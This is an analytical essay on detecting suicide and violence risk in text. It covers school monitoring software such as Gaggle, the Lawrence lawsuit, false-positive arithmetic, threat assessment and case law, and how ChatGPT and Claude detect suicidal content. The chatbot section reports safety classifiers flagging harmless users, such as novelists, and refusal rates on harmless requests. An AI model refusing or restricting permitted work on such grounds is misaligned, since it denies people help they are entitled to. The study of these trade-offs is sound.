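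RAND's *Artificial Intelligence–Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk* (Ayer, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2023) examines this argument most fully and draws on interviews with parents, advocates and school staff. According to K-12 Dive, the report found that monitoring could be one useful way for schools to prevent suicide. But interviewees worried about the security of sensitive data, and about how little oversight or research there was on accuracy. RAND advised districts to ask their communities for feedback and to tell students and caregivers about the monitoring. It also warned that suicide-risk algorithms can compromise privacy and perpetuate inequalities.

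RAND calls its work a preliminary examination. Interviews can show that staff value the alerts and how they respond to them, but not how many students would have come to harm without the alerts.

Educators who have used the software told the Associated Press that it had saved lives, and Lawrence officials said that Gaggle had detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. If "dozens" means 60, all within the ten months of data, they were about 5 percent of the alerts. Anne Costello, a member of the Lawrence school board, defended the software as a trade "for the greater good". That trade could well be worthwhile if the other alerts did little harm.

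These accounts deserve some weight, because a counsellor who finds a student with pills and a note has good reason to think that the alert mattered. Most cases are less clear. In the federal survey, about 28 adolescents attempted suicide for every 100 who had serious thoughts of it in the same year, and very few died. When an alert leads a school to a student with suicidal thoughts, that student needs help, but the school usually can't know whether they would have attempted suicide or would have told a friend or parent the next day.

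A state could answer the question by choosing at random which schools start monitoring this year and which start later, then comparing suicide attempts, hospital visits and arrests. If monitoring cut attempts by a tenth, from 2.9 to 2.6 percent a year, the trial would need about 50,000 students in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, and more in practice because students at the same school tend to resemble one another. Detecting a similar reduction in deaths would take more than 10 million students in each group, even if their suicide rate were as high as the rate for all ages. A trial that measures attempts is feasible because so many districts are already buying the software, but one that measures deaths is not, so a claim about lives saved will probably have to rest on evidence about attempts.

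The comparison should also include other ways to spend the money. Lawrence signed a $162,000 contract in 2023, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district ceases its use of student-monitoring software Gaggle*. Scanning ran from November 2023 until about the summer of 2025. If alerts came at a steady rate, Lawrence paid very roughly $70 for each one, or $200 for each one that officials did not dismiss, not counting staff time. Hiring a counsellor costs more but does not require scanning everyone's email.

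### What a false alarm does to a student

Many of Lawrence's 800 or so non-issues probably did the student no harm, because an official glanced at an essay and closed the file. Others did more harm, as when administrators called students from a photography class to the principal's office because Gaggle had flagged their work as containing nudity. The system had already deleted the pictures from the students' Google Drives, and the students could show that the alarm was false only because some of them had copies on their own devices. A student without a backup would have lost both the work and the best evidence for their defence. The district later adjusted the settings to reduce such errors.

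Another Lawrence student, Natasha Torkzaban, says the software flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". College applicants often write about hardships they have overcome, so a detector that reacts to such words will often flag people describing a recovery.

An alert can also reveal something that a student had kept private. Time describes reports that AI software disproportionately flags the searches of LGBTQ+ students, and that school officials who follow up may disclose a student's sexual orientation or gender identity without consent. Even when an alert correctly identifies a gay student in distress, the student may end up much worse off once a hostile parent learns the reason for it. Districts can also customise what the software looks for, and Kristin Woelfel of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that somebody at a school could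 decide to find all the students in a particular category.

Unequal flag rates are harder to interpret than they look. Take a detector with 80 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity. In a group where 1 percent of students are in danger, it flags

$$0.01 \times 0.80 + 0.99 \times 0.05 = 0.0575$$

or about 5.8 percent of them. In a group where 4 percent are in danger, it flags 8 percent, although it is equally accurate for both. But it would also flag 8 percent of a group at 1 percent risk if its false-positive rate for that group were 7.3 percent instead of 5, perhaps because it reacts to words such as "gay" or "trans". In the first case 40 percent of the flags are correct, and in the second only 10 percent are. To tell the two apart, an auditor needs to know what each alert turned out to be, for each group of students. Time points out that companies are not open about how and when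 their systems generate alerts, which makes such an audit difficult. It also cites a 2023 study in which monitoring programs consistently flagged content about race, gender and sexual orientation, which makes the second explanation more plausible without establishing how much of the difference it accounts for.

Contact with the police makes a mistake even more harmful. Elizabeth Laird of the Center for Democracy and Technology told the Associated Press that monitoring has "routinized" the presence of law enforcement in students' lives, including at home. Two years after her arrest, the Tennessee girl was still terrified of running into one of the officers. She had also told her mother afterwards, "I thought you hated me," because she had not understood why her parents stayed away that night.

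Alerts from social media companies can also lead to such arrests. Shahar Pasch, an education lawyer in Florida, represented a girl who joked about school shootings in a private Snapchat story. Snapchat's detection system flagged the joke, the company alerted the FBI, and police arrested her at school within hours. These cases show how severe the harm can be, but not how common it is, because nobody seems to have counted the arrests that follow either kind of alert.

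### When the response is a psychiatric hospital

Sam Boyd, an attorney with the Southern Poverty Law Center, says many children who go through an involuntary examination remember it as traumatic and damaging. A supporter of monitoring could accept that and still argue that a frightening few days in hospital are better than a death, but this assumes the hospital stay makes a death less likely.

Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy (2025), in *A Danger to Self and Others*, tested that assumption for adults in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. Comparing people whom doctors hospitalised with people they released would be misleading, because doctors try to hospitalise those in more danger. But emergency doctors in the county take the most urgent patient next on the list, so chance largely determines which doctor evaluates whom. The share of patients hospitalised also varies widely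 between doctors, from 64 percent near the lenient end to 93 percent near the strict end.

Some patients were therefore hospitalised only because they happened to see a strict doctor. The researchers could estimate the effect on this group by comparing doctors on the same shifts:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\text{outcome rate with strict doctors} - \text{outcome rate with lenient doctors}}{\text{share hospitalised by strict doctors} - \text{share hospitalised by lenient doctors}}$$

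If strict doctors hospitalise 10 more patients in every 100 than lenient doctors do, and 0.1 more of every 100 die, then hospitalisation raises the risk of death for those 10 patients by an average of one percentage point. The method works only if strict and lenient doctors see similar patients. The researchers checked this and found that a patient's age, sex, education and other recorded traits did not predict how strict their doctor was.

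The study covered 16,630 first evaluations by 424 doctors between 2014 and 2023. An estimated 43 percent of the patients were borderline cases, whom some doctors would have hospitalised and others released. The table gives the estimates per 1,000 borderline patients.

| Outcome within three months | If released | If hospitalised |
|---|---|---|
| Death by suicide or overdose | 11 | 21 |
| Charge for a violent crime | 33 | 59 |

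Hospitalisation nearly doubled both of the risks it is supposed to reduce. This may be partly because it disrupted people's lives. Earnings fell by about 19 percent in the following quarter, and more people who had not recently used a homeless shelter went to one. Outpatient care might have offset the damage, but patients were no more likely to get it afterwards.

Emanuel and colleagues describe their findings as preliminary. The findings do not cover people whom every doctor would hospitalise, and hospitalisation may well save lives among them. Allegheny County also hospitalises a relatively high share of those evaluated, 78 percent, so a borderline patient there may be in less danger than one in a place that hospitalises fewer people. The study compared hospitalisation with release and a referral to voluntary outpatient services. Releasing people without any offer of help might have had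 worse results.

It is unclear how far this applies to flagged students, because the study covered people aged 18 to 64, which includes only a few students in their last year of school. The study left out minors because parents usually share in the decision and hospitals may choose a doctor with experience of children. A 14-year-old is also unlikely to lose a job or a flat. She could miss school, fall out with the parents who agreed to the admission, or decide never to confide in a counsellor again, but nobody has shown that these effects would be as harmful as those the study measured in adults.

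Borderline cases may be more common among flagged students than in the Allegheny County study. There, relatives who had seen or heard something alarming made nearly half of the referrals, and half of the cases involved a reported suicide attempt, whereas a Gaggle alert may rest on one sentence in a document. The study is a strong reason to doubt that sending a student to hospital is the safe choice when the evidence is unclear, though it gives no reason to leave a student alone after finding a plan for that night. The harm from a needless response, which bears on the threshold for acting, could include a higher risk of the outcome that the school is trying to prevent.

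Florida could find out more without much difficulty by linking school alerts to later hospital and death records, as Allegheny County links its own, and comparing students with similar cases who saw different evaluators. Polk's 72 cases are far too few for this, so the state would have to combine data from many districts.

### Self-censorship and the Lawrence lawsuit

Monitoring can only change what students write if they know about it, and Pasch says students often don't realise that anyone is watching chats they think are private. RAND's advice to tell them is surely right on grounds of fairness, but it makes detection harder because students who know about the scanning can move the conversation to a personal phone. Students who have only a school laptop can't do this, and O'Daffer and Bloss conclude that they are under heavier surveillance. The poorest students are therefore likely to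 have the fewest places to write privately.

Nobody appears to have measured how much students censor themselves on monitored accounts, but there are plausible reasons to expect that they do. The editors of The Budget, the student newspaper at Lawrence High School, argued that Gaggle interfered with their reporting because it could scan interview notes and other confidential material in their school accounts. A student who wants to tell a reporter about a teacher, or about a friend's overdose, has a good reason to stay quiet if the district might see the notes. In April 2024, administrators agreed to exempt student journalists from the scanning.

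The students say that the district never honoured the exemption. On 1 August 2025, nine current and former students sued. According to The Budget, the complaint alleges that since November 2023 the district had had every student's school Google account scanned around the clock without suspecting anyone in particular, and that Gaggle had removed students' work. The students argue that this violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech and a free press and the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches.

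The district denies violating anyone's rights. According to the Lawrence Journal-World, it argues that the material Gaggle flagged was not protected speech, and that two administrators named in the suit had immunity because they had not violated any clearly established right. The first argument is harder to make for the non-issues, since a student would normally expect a homework essay or a class photograph to be protected.

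The Lawrence school district kept scanning student accounts after its contract with Gaggle ended in the summer of 2025. It switched to ManagedMethods without a board vote, as the Lawrence Journal-World's *School district replaces Gaggle with new monitoring software without board vote* reports. The new software monitors Google Docs, Gmail and Drive for self-harm, violent or threatening content, and lewd images. Student journalists asked for the contracts and internal messages about the change and waited months for a proper answer, so the plaintiffs added complaints under the state's open records law to their suit in November 2025.

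The students won the dispute over records. The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school district must answer record requests from plaintiffs* describes an April 2026 ruling that the district had to comply quickly. The constitutional claims continue against the district, but no longer against the school board and the two administrators. Schneider (2026), in *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit*, reports that Judge Kathryn Vratil found the district had not acted in good faith over the records and in the summer ordered it to pay more than $113,000 of the students' legal fees, over two-thirds of the price of the Gaggle contract.

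The court has not yet decided whether scanning every student's account is constitutional, and a jury trial is scheduled for January 2027. A ruling for the students could force other districts to limit what they scan, or to scan a student's account only when they have some reason to suspect that student, while a ruling for the district would leave decisions about scanning mostly to school boards and state legislatures.

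## Violent writing before attacks

Schools scan students' accounts for threats partly because so many school attackers told somebody beforehand. Researchers call this leakage, which *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings* (Peterson, Erickson and colleagues, 2021) defines as telling a third party of an intent to harm a target. A plan in a diary that nobody else reads is therefore not leakage. The review *Leaking in Intimate Partner Homicide* distinguishes leakage from "leaking", a broader term that also covers violent fantasies, preparations and an interest in earlier attacks, provided other people could notice them. This includes more attackers, but also many teenagers who are merely fascinated by the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School.

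### How often attackers tell someone

Peterson and colleagues used diaries, court files, news reports and other public records to study 170 people who committed public mass shootings in the United States. The U.S. Secret Service's *Protecting America's Schools* (2019) covers 41 school attacks between 2008 and 2017, most of them much smaller, and examines 35 of the attackers closely.

| Study | Attackers | What counted as a warning | Share who gave one |
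|---|---|---|---|
| Peterson and colleagues | 170 mass shooters, 1966–2019 | Telling a third party of an intent to do harm | 46.5% |
| Peterson and colleagues | The same 170 | Telling a third party about a shooting in particular | 21% |
| Peterson and colleagues | The 13 who attacked primary or secondary schools | Telling a third party of an intent to do harm | 92% |
| U.S. Secret Service | 35 school attackers, 2008–2017 | Threatening the target or sharing an intent to attack | 77% |

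Much of this leakage never appears in text. Of the 79 mass shooters who leaked, 52 did so in person. Only 24, or about one in seven of all 170 shooters, used letters, other writing, the telephone, text messages or the internet. Many of these attacks happened before social media existed, and the more recent school attackers wrote more. Of those 35 attackers, 20 sent someone a worrying electronic message, 17 posted something worrying online, and 12 put worrying thoughts into school assignments, such as essays on violent topics or drawings of weapons. These counts include much that was not a threat.

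A warning may also come too late to prevent an attack. One 15-year-old told a friend in class that she was going to make another girl feel "pain", showed the friend her handgun and began to cry. She shot the girl within the hour. *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack*, a case study of the 2018 shooting in Pittsburgh, finds only one post by the attacker that counts as leakage, which he published about a minute before the attack.

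The Secret Service also examined 67 school plots that were discovered in time (*Averting Targeted School Violence*, 2021). In nearly all of them, the plotters had shared their intentions. This is encouraging but partly circular, because a plot that nobody mentions is unlikely to be discovered and counted. In 23 of 35 cases in the study of completed attacks, classmates or adults had seen at least one seriously alarming act, such as a threat or a weapon at school, and failed to report it. Getting people to report what they already know might therefore achieve more than screening all students' writing.

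Peterson and colleagues also tested whether people leak because they want fame or because they are asking for help. Punishment might be a reasonable response to the first, but it could make the crisis worse for someone asking for help. The results favour the second explanation. About 73 percent of the shooters who had received counselling leaked, compared with about 36 percent of the others, and leakage was also more common among those who had been suicidal beforehand. No measure of fame-seeking was clearly associated with leakage, although the paper's main table wrongly showed a strong association until *Errors in Table* (2022) corrected it. But counselling may leave records and witnesses that make leakage easier for researchers to find. The study also can't show whether help would have stopped the shooters, because everyone in it went on to kill.

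### Working backwards from an attack

"Half of attackers gave a warning" tells us how likely a warning was, given that an attack followed. A teacher holding a violent story needs to know how likely an attack is, given the story. Bayes' rule connects the two:

$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{warning}) = \frac{P(\text{warning}\mid\text{attack}) \times P(\text{attack})}{P(\text{warning})}$$

Studies of attackers can measure how often attackers gave a warning beforehand. They can't measure how likely someone who gives a warning is to attack, because that requires counting everyone who gave a similar warning, including those who then did nothing. For example, one 14-year-old who fired at a police officer in his school had earlier written a class report called "The Columbine High School Massacre". Many other students must have written about the same subject, but nobody goes back to examine the homework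 of those who didn't attack anyone. The same caution applies when violent chatbot conversations come to light after an attack, as they did after the 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

The survey of American adults that Gavin described gives some idea of the size of the missing group. Its figures imply that about 1.5 percent of adults, or four million people, have told someone they had seriously thought about shooting another person. Peterson and colleagues found 79 mass shooters over 54 years who had leaked their plans. The comparison is rough, since some of the four million may have meant a single person, and some may have gone on to commit a violent crime other than a mass shooting. But even if it is wrong by a factor of a hundred, almost no one who says such a thing becomes a mass shooter.

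An invented example shows how this affects a detector. Suppose there are 50 million students, roughly the number in American public schools, and 10 of them plan an attack in a given year. (The 41 attacks that the Secret Service examined took place over ten years, or about four a year, but some plans are never carried out.) A detector scans everything the students write with 99 percent sensitivity and 99.9 percent specificity, which would be extraordinary for a prediction of human behaviour.

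$$\text{true flags} = 10 \times 0.99 = 9.9$$

$$\text{false flags} = 49{,}999{,}990 \times 0.001 \approx 50{,}000$$

About one flag in 5,000 is correct. For half the flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only one student in five million, a specificity of 99.99998 percent.

The United States has roughly 100,000 public schools, so an average school would get one false flag every two years and one true flag about every 10,000 years. Staff who never saw the system work would have every reason to stop taking it seriously. If every state made schools report every threat to the police, as Tennessee does, the false flags would lead to 50,000 needless police cases a year.

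### What the language tools recognise

Few people carry out attacks, so developers have little text to train detection models on. Most developers use manifestos, which attackers write to explain themselves, and compare them with other writing.

The best-documented tool is the word list described in *The Grievance Dictionary*. To build it, van der Vegt, Mozes and colleagues (2020) asked 21 threat-assessment specialists what they look for in a text, and turned the answers into 22 categories, including weaponry, planning, desperation and grievance (a sense of having been wronged). Thirteen PhD students suggested words for each category, software added related ones, and then 2,318 people recruited online rated how well the words fitted. The dictionary's main version scores a text by the percentage of its words that belong to each category.

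The researchers cut 22 manifestos by lone-actor terrorists into 4,572 excerpts of about 100 words. They tested whether a classifier using the dictionary's scores could tell these from ordinary blog and forum posts, and from posts on Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. The early and the published versions of the paper give strikingly different results for the comparison with ordinary posts:

| Version | Accuracy | Recall | Specificity | Precision |
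|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version, 2020 | 97% | 94% | 97% | 17% |
| Published version | 96% | 96% | 97% | 97% |

Precision probably jumped because the published test used equal numbers of manifesto excerpts and ordinary posts. The published version also used a better type of classifier, but that does not explain the jump, because the other three figures hardly changed. The early version's precision is what one would expect if manifesto excerpts made up less than 1 percent of the test, which was their share of the full collection. Against Stormfront posts, the early version's precision was 12 percent. Manifesto excerpts would be far rarer still on a real forum, where almost nobody is writing a manifesto before an attack.

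In the early version, Van der Vegt and colleagues also ran a test closer to police work. They trained the classifier on manifestos and blogs, then tested it on 500 Stormfront posts and 500 ordinary forum posts. With the dictionary alone, it flagged every Stormfront post but also 90 percent of the ordinary ones. They concluded that the tool was not ready for use on unfamiliar kinds of text.

A text can score high without being hostile. In another test, 789 people each wrote an abusive text aimed at a politician and a stream-of-consciousness essay. According to the published version of *The Grievance Dictionary*, words in the grievance category made up 1.71 percent of the essays, but 0.56 percent of both the abuse and the terrorists' manifestos. The essays also scored higher than the abuse on desperation, frustration and paranoia. A student's journal is probably closer to those essays than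 to a manifesto.

The dictionary's creators say that its main use is measuring language, not predicting violence, and that anyone can tell a manifesto about planning an attack from a blog post about a hobby. They want to compare equally violent texts by people who acted and people who did not, but they had no such data.

*Translating the Grievance Dictionary* (2025) translates the dictionary's word lists into Dutch, German and Italian and checks how consistently they measure each category. In *From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) replace the lists with language models. They point out that the dictionary treats "They threatened us" and "We condemn these threats" as nearly the same evidence, and that it misses "They took everything from me. Tomorrow, they will answer for it" because the passage has no obvious trigger word.

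The researchers drew their sentences from a collection of 169,368 public Facebook posts about subjects such as protests, bushfires and the football World Cup. Native speakers of five languages rated sentences for the dictionary's 22 categories, and smaller models were trained on a large language model's ratings. On sentences where the word list found nothing, giving a model the whole post instead of one sentence raised its average precision from 0.14 to 0.20, a clear improvement on a low score. The researchers estimate that 12.9 percent of randomly drawn sentences expressed at least one of the categories, so even a perfect version of this tool would flag about one sentence in eight on such a platform. The tests compared the models' results with human raters' judgments of what the writers had expressed, and nobody checked what the writers later did.

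*Language Predicts Identity Fusion Across Cultures and Reveals Divergent Pathways to Violence* (Wright, Lane and Shults, 2026) describes a program that scores text for identity fusion, the feeling of being inseparable from a group or cause. Earlier research links fusion to willingness to fight or die for the group. The program works partly by detecting implicit metaphors, such as treating the group as family. The researchers tested it on accounts of religious experience and church services by people in Britain and Singapore who had also answered a questionnaire about fusion. The correlation between the program's scores and the questionnaire scores ranged from 0.31 to 0.55, which is moderate at best, and rose when the researchers excluded short answers.

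They then applied the program to 18 extremist manifestos. They expected attackers with personal grievances, such as bullying or a lost job, to be less fused with a group than ideological attackers, but the two scored about the same. The study had no manifestos by people who stayed peaceful, so it can't show whether scores differ between attackers and other people. A high score alone also wouldn't mean much, since devout churchgoers and football fans can be strongly fused with a group too.

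Wright and colleagues criticize an older tool, the Violence Risk Index, much more harshly. They argue that its developers tested it on the same manifestos they had used to build it, removed false alarms by hand, and did not report how many there had been. Without that filtering, it performed no better than chance. Wright and colleagues also say that substituting their own fusion score improved the prediction of violence risk by more than 240 percent, but it is easy to achieve a large percentage gain over a tool that barely works. All three researchers are affiliated with CulturePulse, a company that supplied half of the manifestos, so they have an interest in the comparison.

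Each of these tools recognises a kind of document, an emotion or a psychological state, but no one has tested whether that predicts an attack.

### Narrowing the group first

Threat assessment avoids some of this problem because it considers only people who have been reported for a threat or alarming behaviour, which is a far smaller group. A team, usually including a school administrator, a mental health professional and a police officer, tries to find out whether the person is moving towards an attack. It looks for signs that the person has chosen a target or date, tried to get a weapon, or visited the target or the planned location. The original text is only one piece of evidence, and often not the most useful.

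If 1 percent of the 50 million students make a comparable threat in a year, and 77 percent of the 10 planners do, then about 8 of 500,000 threats are real, or one in 65,000. Suppose the team then finds a detailed plan and a recently acquired gun, and each is 100 times as common among real planners as among other students who make threats. If the two are independent, they multiply the odds by 10,000, and the probability that the threat is real rises to about 13 percent. These likelihood ratios are invented, and the true figure would be lower because a plan and a gun often go together. Software given only the threat can't make this adjustment.

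The action threshold from the debate about suicide prediction also applies here. At a probability of one in 65,000, a response is justified if missing an attack would be more than 65,000 times as bad as responding needlessly. A ten-minute conversation with the student probably meets that standard, but arresting 65,000 children to stop one attack is much harder to defend.

Research comparing people who made threats supports looking beyond the wording. *Threats to public figures and association with approach* compares people who went on to approach the public figure they had threatened with those who did not. It treats approach as a stand-in for violence, although most people who approach a public figure never attack. How plausible the threat sounded made no significant difference, but conditional wording, such as "if" or "as long as", did. In a mixed group of 126 people, 22 of the 40 who approached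 had used conditional wording, compared with 26 of the 86 who did not approach. That is a likelihood ratio of only 1.8, which raises the probability of an approach from 32 to 46 percent. The probability is high because these people had already come to the authorities' attention.

A careful threat assessment can still fail. Only four of the Secret Service's 35 school attackers had been referred to a threat assessment team. In one of those cases, 15 students reported that a boy had made threats on the school bus. The school suspended him for five days. The team interviewed him, his family, his classmates and his teachers, and learned that he had spoken of his "dream of killing students". An officer searched his home for weapons and found only paintball guns. The team rated him 4 on a scale from 1 (highest risk) to 5 (lowest). He later shot a classmate and a teacher, both of whom survived.

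The most studied system for schools is the Virginia guidelines, which the psychologist Dewey Cornell and colleagues at the University of Virginia developed in the early 2000s. The guidelines separate transient threats, such as jokes and angry outbursts that the student soon explains or takes back, from substantive threats, where an intent to harm someone seems to last beyond the moment. A school team can resolve a transient threat with an explanation or an apology. If the threat is substantive, the team warns the intended victim and takes other precautions. In the most serious cases, it also arranges a mental health evaluation and a safety plan.

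In the first field test, published in 2004, teams in 35 schools handled 188 threats and classed about 70 percent as transient. When researchers followed up, principals knew of no threat that a student had carried out. This is weak evidence that the method worked. If one threat in 65,000 leads to an attack, 188 threats would almost certainly lead to none, whatever the schools did. Even if 1 percent of threats led to attacks, there would be about a 15 percent chance of seeing none in 188 cases.

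A later study of 844 threats in Virginia schools, by Burnette, Datta and Cornell (2018), is a better test of the distinction. Students were more likely to try to carry out threats that teams had classed as substantive. However, they rarely tried to carry out either kind, and the study included threats of ordinary fights as well as shootings. The teams' responses may also have prevented some attempts, which would make the classification look less accurate than it was.

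The strongest evidence on the guidelines concerns how schools treat students who make threats. In a randomised trial that Cornell, Allen and Fan published in 2012, 40 schools either adopted the guidelines or waited a year, and the researchers followed 201 students who had made threats. Students in schools using the guidelines had about four times the odds of receiving counselling and about a third the odds of a long suspension. So the guidelines reduced the harm done to these students, nearly all of whom posed no danger. The trial was far too small to show whether the guidelines prevent attacks.

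Peterson and colleagues object that sorting threats this way may be too narrow. More than half of the shooters who leaked talked about violence in general, without mentioning a shooting, and a team looking for specific plans might have dismissed them. This is a good reason to offer help after vague threats too, but a weaker reason to classify more of them as dangerous, since vague threats are presumably also the most common kind among people who never hurt anyone.

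### A notebook, a poem and the criminal law

When students challenge a school's response in court, judges decide whether the school was allowed to act on what it knew. They do not have to decide whether the writing predicted an attack.

*LaVine v. Blaine School District* (2001) concerned James LaVine, a student in Washington State who showed his English teacher a poem called "Last Words", whose narrator kills 28 people at his school and fears that he may do it again. School officials knew that LaVine had had suicidal thoughts, had recently broken up with his girlfriend and was reportedly following her, and had been in conflict with his father. Several school shootings had also been in the news. The school expelled him on an emergency basis, then let him return after a psychiatrist evaluated him.

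The federal appeals court called it a close case but upheld the expulsion because the poem and the other facts together gave officials reason to expect serious disruption or violence. It also ruled that the school could not keep damaging documents about the incident in LaVine's file once the concern had passed. This matters for monitoring systems because they can keep a record of a false alarm indefinitely.

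*Ponce v. Socorro Independent School District* (2007) concerned a Texas student who kept a notebook, written as a first-person diary, about a pseudo-Nazi group at his school and a planned attack like the one at Columbine. He showed it to a classmate, who told a teacher. The student said it was fiction, and his mother confirmed that he wrote creatively. An assistant principal took the notebook home, read it several times and decided it was a threat. The school suspended the student for three days and recommended sending him to an alternative school. Police arrested him, but prosecutors declined to bring charges.

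A lower court had sided with the family, finding too little evidence that the notebook would disrupt the school. The appeals court reversed that decision, holding that the First Amendment does not protect student speech that threatens a mass attack on a school, and that officials need not first show that disruption was likely. The court based its reasoning on the severity of the possible harm, which also affects the action threshold, but it did not estimate how probable the harm was. Under this approach, a student's violent fiction may have less protection if it is written convincingly.

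In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court considered the case of a man who had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer who never replied. It held that to convict someone of making a true threat, prosecutors must prove that he was at least reckless, meaning that he consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take his words as threatening violence. They do not have to prove that he intended to frighten anyone or planned to carry out the threat.

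The rule therefore depends on what the writer understood about his readers, which no text detector measures. Someone who keeps a story about murder in a locked drawer has hardly disregarded a risk that it will frighten anybody. It is less clear how a court should treat a student who writes the same story in an account he knows his school scans.

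## How chatbots detect and respond to suicidal content

Schools and courts usually deal with a troubling text after the writer has finished it, whereas a chatbot replies within seconds, while the person may still be deciding what to say next. Gatekeeping is an AI system's decision to continue, interrupt, refuse, restrict or report based on what it has read. Most gatekeeping by chatbots is far milder than an arrest or a hospital admission, but it affects many more people.

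### How many users show signs of danger

The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, or about 1.2 million people at the time. It also estimated that 0.05 percent of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent. OpenAI does not appear to have published a newer estimate. ChatGPT had over a billion weekly users by September 2026, so 0.15 percent would now be at least 1.5 million people.

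OpenAI warns that these initial estimates may change materially. In a footnote on the trade-off between precision and recall, it writes, "To get useful recall, we have to tolerate some false positives."

The company has not published its detector's error rates, so suppose sensitivity is 90 percent and specificity is 99 percent. Among a million weekly users, 1,500 are true cases, and the detector flags 1,350 of them. It also flags 1 percent of the other 998,500 users, or 9,985 people.

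$$\text{PPV} = \frac{1{,}350}{1{,}350 + 9{,}985} \approx 0.12$$

About 12 percent of the flagged users are true cases, and most of those will not attempt suicide that week.

False positives also affect the 0.15 percent itself if OpenAI used a detector to produce it, as it presumably did. The prevalence *m* that a detector measures is the sum of its correct and incorrect flags:

$$m = p \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-p) \times \text{false-positive rate}$$

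If sensitivity is still 90 percent and the false-positive rate is only 0.1 percent, a measured prevalence of 0.15 percent corresponds to a true prevalence *p* of about 0.056 percent, and two-thirds of the measured cases are false positives. With a false-positive rate of 0.15 percent, the detector would report the same prevalence even if no user were suicidal. With a rate of 0.01 percent, the true prevalence would be about 0.156 percent, slightly above the measured one.

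Survey data suggest the true figure is not close to zero. In a year, 5.3 percent of US adults have serious thoughts of suicide. Even if each of them had these thoughts in only one week, about 0.1 percent of adults would have them in any given week, and many people have them for much longer. But not everyone who has such thoughts tells a chatbot. OpenAI's estimate is therefore plausible, but it could be two or three times too high or too low.

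### A thousand messages

People send chatbots many messages, and each one is another chance for a false alarm. If the false-positive rate is 0.1 percent per message and the errors are independent, the probability that a harmless person triggers at least one flag in 1,000 messages is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

A detector that correctly clears 99.9 percent of harmless messages would flag 63 percent of harmless users at least once within 1,000 messages. Someone who sends 20 messages a day would reach that number in seven weeks.

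False alarms are not independent of one another, because some people write about death much more often than others. Suppose that all the false alarms come from 10 percent of harmless users, and that 1 percent of these users' messages trigger one. Each of these users would get about ten false alarms per 1,000 messages, and the other 90 percent would get none. Novelists, nurses and bereaved people would probably be over-represented among those flagged. If a company reports only its error rate per message, readers can't tell whether its false alarms are concentrated in a few users or spread across many.

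### Warning signs spread over several conversations

Chatbots can also miss danger that emerges slowly. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards are less reliable in long conversations. ChatGPT might give a helpline number when someone first mentions suicide, but after many more messages it might give an answer that breaks OpenAI's rules. The company also says its classifiers sometimes underestimate how severe a message is and fail to block answers they should.

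OpenAI has since tried several remedies. It moves sensitive conversations to models it considers safer. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced safety summaries, which are short factual notes about earlier signs of serious danger. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes, and ChatGPT uses them in later conversations if they are relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time but does not specify how long.

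A user might write on Monday that she can't see a reason to go on, then start a new chat on Thursday to ask for help with a letter giving away her dog. Thursday's request is ordinary on its own, since people give dogs away when they move house or develop allergies. A note about what she wrote on Monday makes it much more likely that she is preparing for suicide.

OpenAI tested these changes on conversations designed to imitate high-risk situations. Safe responses about suicide and self-harm improved by 50 percent within long conversations and by 39 percent across separate ones. For harm to others, the improvements were 16 and 52 percent, respectively. OpenAI does not give the starting rates, so a 50 percent improvement could mean a rise from 60 to 90 percent or from 30 to 45 percent.

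The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations. The lower accuracy score matters because an error in a note can affect several later conversations. If the model records a character's despair as the novelist's own, ChatGPT may treat her next few harmless requests as signs of risk. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary responses with and without the notes, but it did not report how often the model writes a note about someone who was never in danger.

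### Anthropic's classifier and banner

Anthropic uses a small AI model, separate from its chatbot Claude, to scan active chats on Claude.ai. When the model detects a possible need for help, a banner appears with links to a helpline. Anthropic says in *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* that it would rather offer support to people who don't need it than miss someone who does. Users can dismiss the banner for about two hours, and neither using nor ignoring it affects their account.

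The classifier deliberately covers more than suicidal users. Anthropic's published protocol also includes people who want to help someone else in distress, and fiction with significant themes of suicide or self-harm. A novelist who sees the banner therefore counts as a correct detection under Anthropic's definition, but would be a false positive if the aim were to find people in danger. The definition is reasonable for showing a banner, but its flags would be a very poor basis for contacting anyone other than the user.

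The protocol also says that Anthropic runs this detection in its consumer application. A journaling app that another company builds on Claude might not show the banner, so its developer would have to provide something similar.

### Tests of missed risk

Anthropic published the following results in December 2025, for tests without the standing instructions, or system prompt, that Claude normally gets on Claude.ai.

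| Test | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate response to one clearly risky message | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Refusal of a harmless request | 0% | 0.075% | 0.075% |
| Appropriate response over a longer conversation | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Recovery after an older model's earlier replies | 36% | 73% | 91% |

The models score almost the same on the single-message test but differ widely in longer conversations. The refusal rates are low, but they were measured on clearly harmless requests, such as questions about suicide prevention research. Anthropic gave no refusal rate for a separate group of ambiguous messages, which includes fiction and indirect expressions of distress and would include most dark diary entries.

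Later scores are hard to compare with these. *Section 8*, a set of third-party notes on an April 2026 system card (a company's report on its tests of a new model), lists scores of 94 percent for Claude Mythos Preview and 64 percent for Opus 4.6 in longer conversations about suicide and self-harm. The older Opus 4.5 scored 86 percent in the earlier test, but the notes mention updated graders, so the marking had probably changed.

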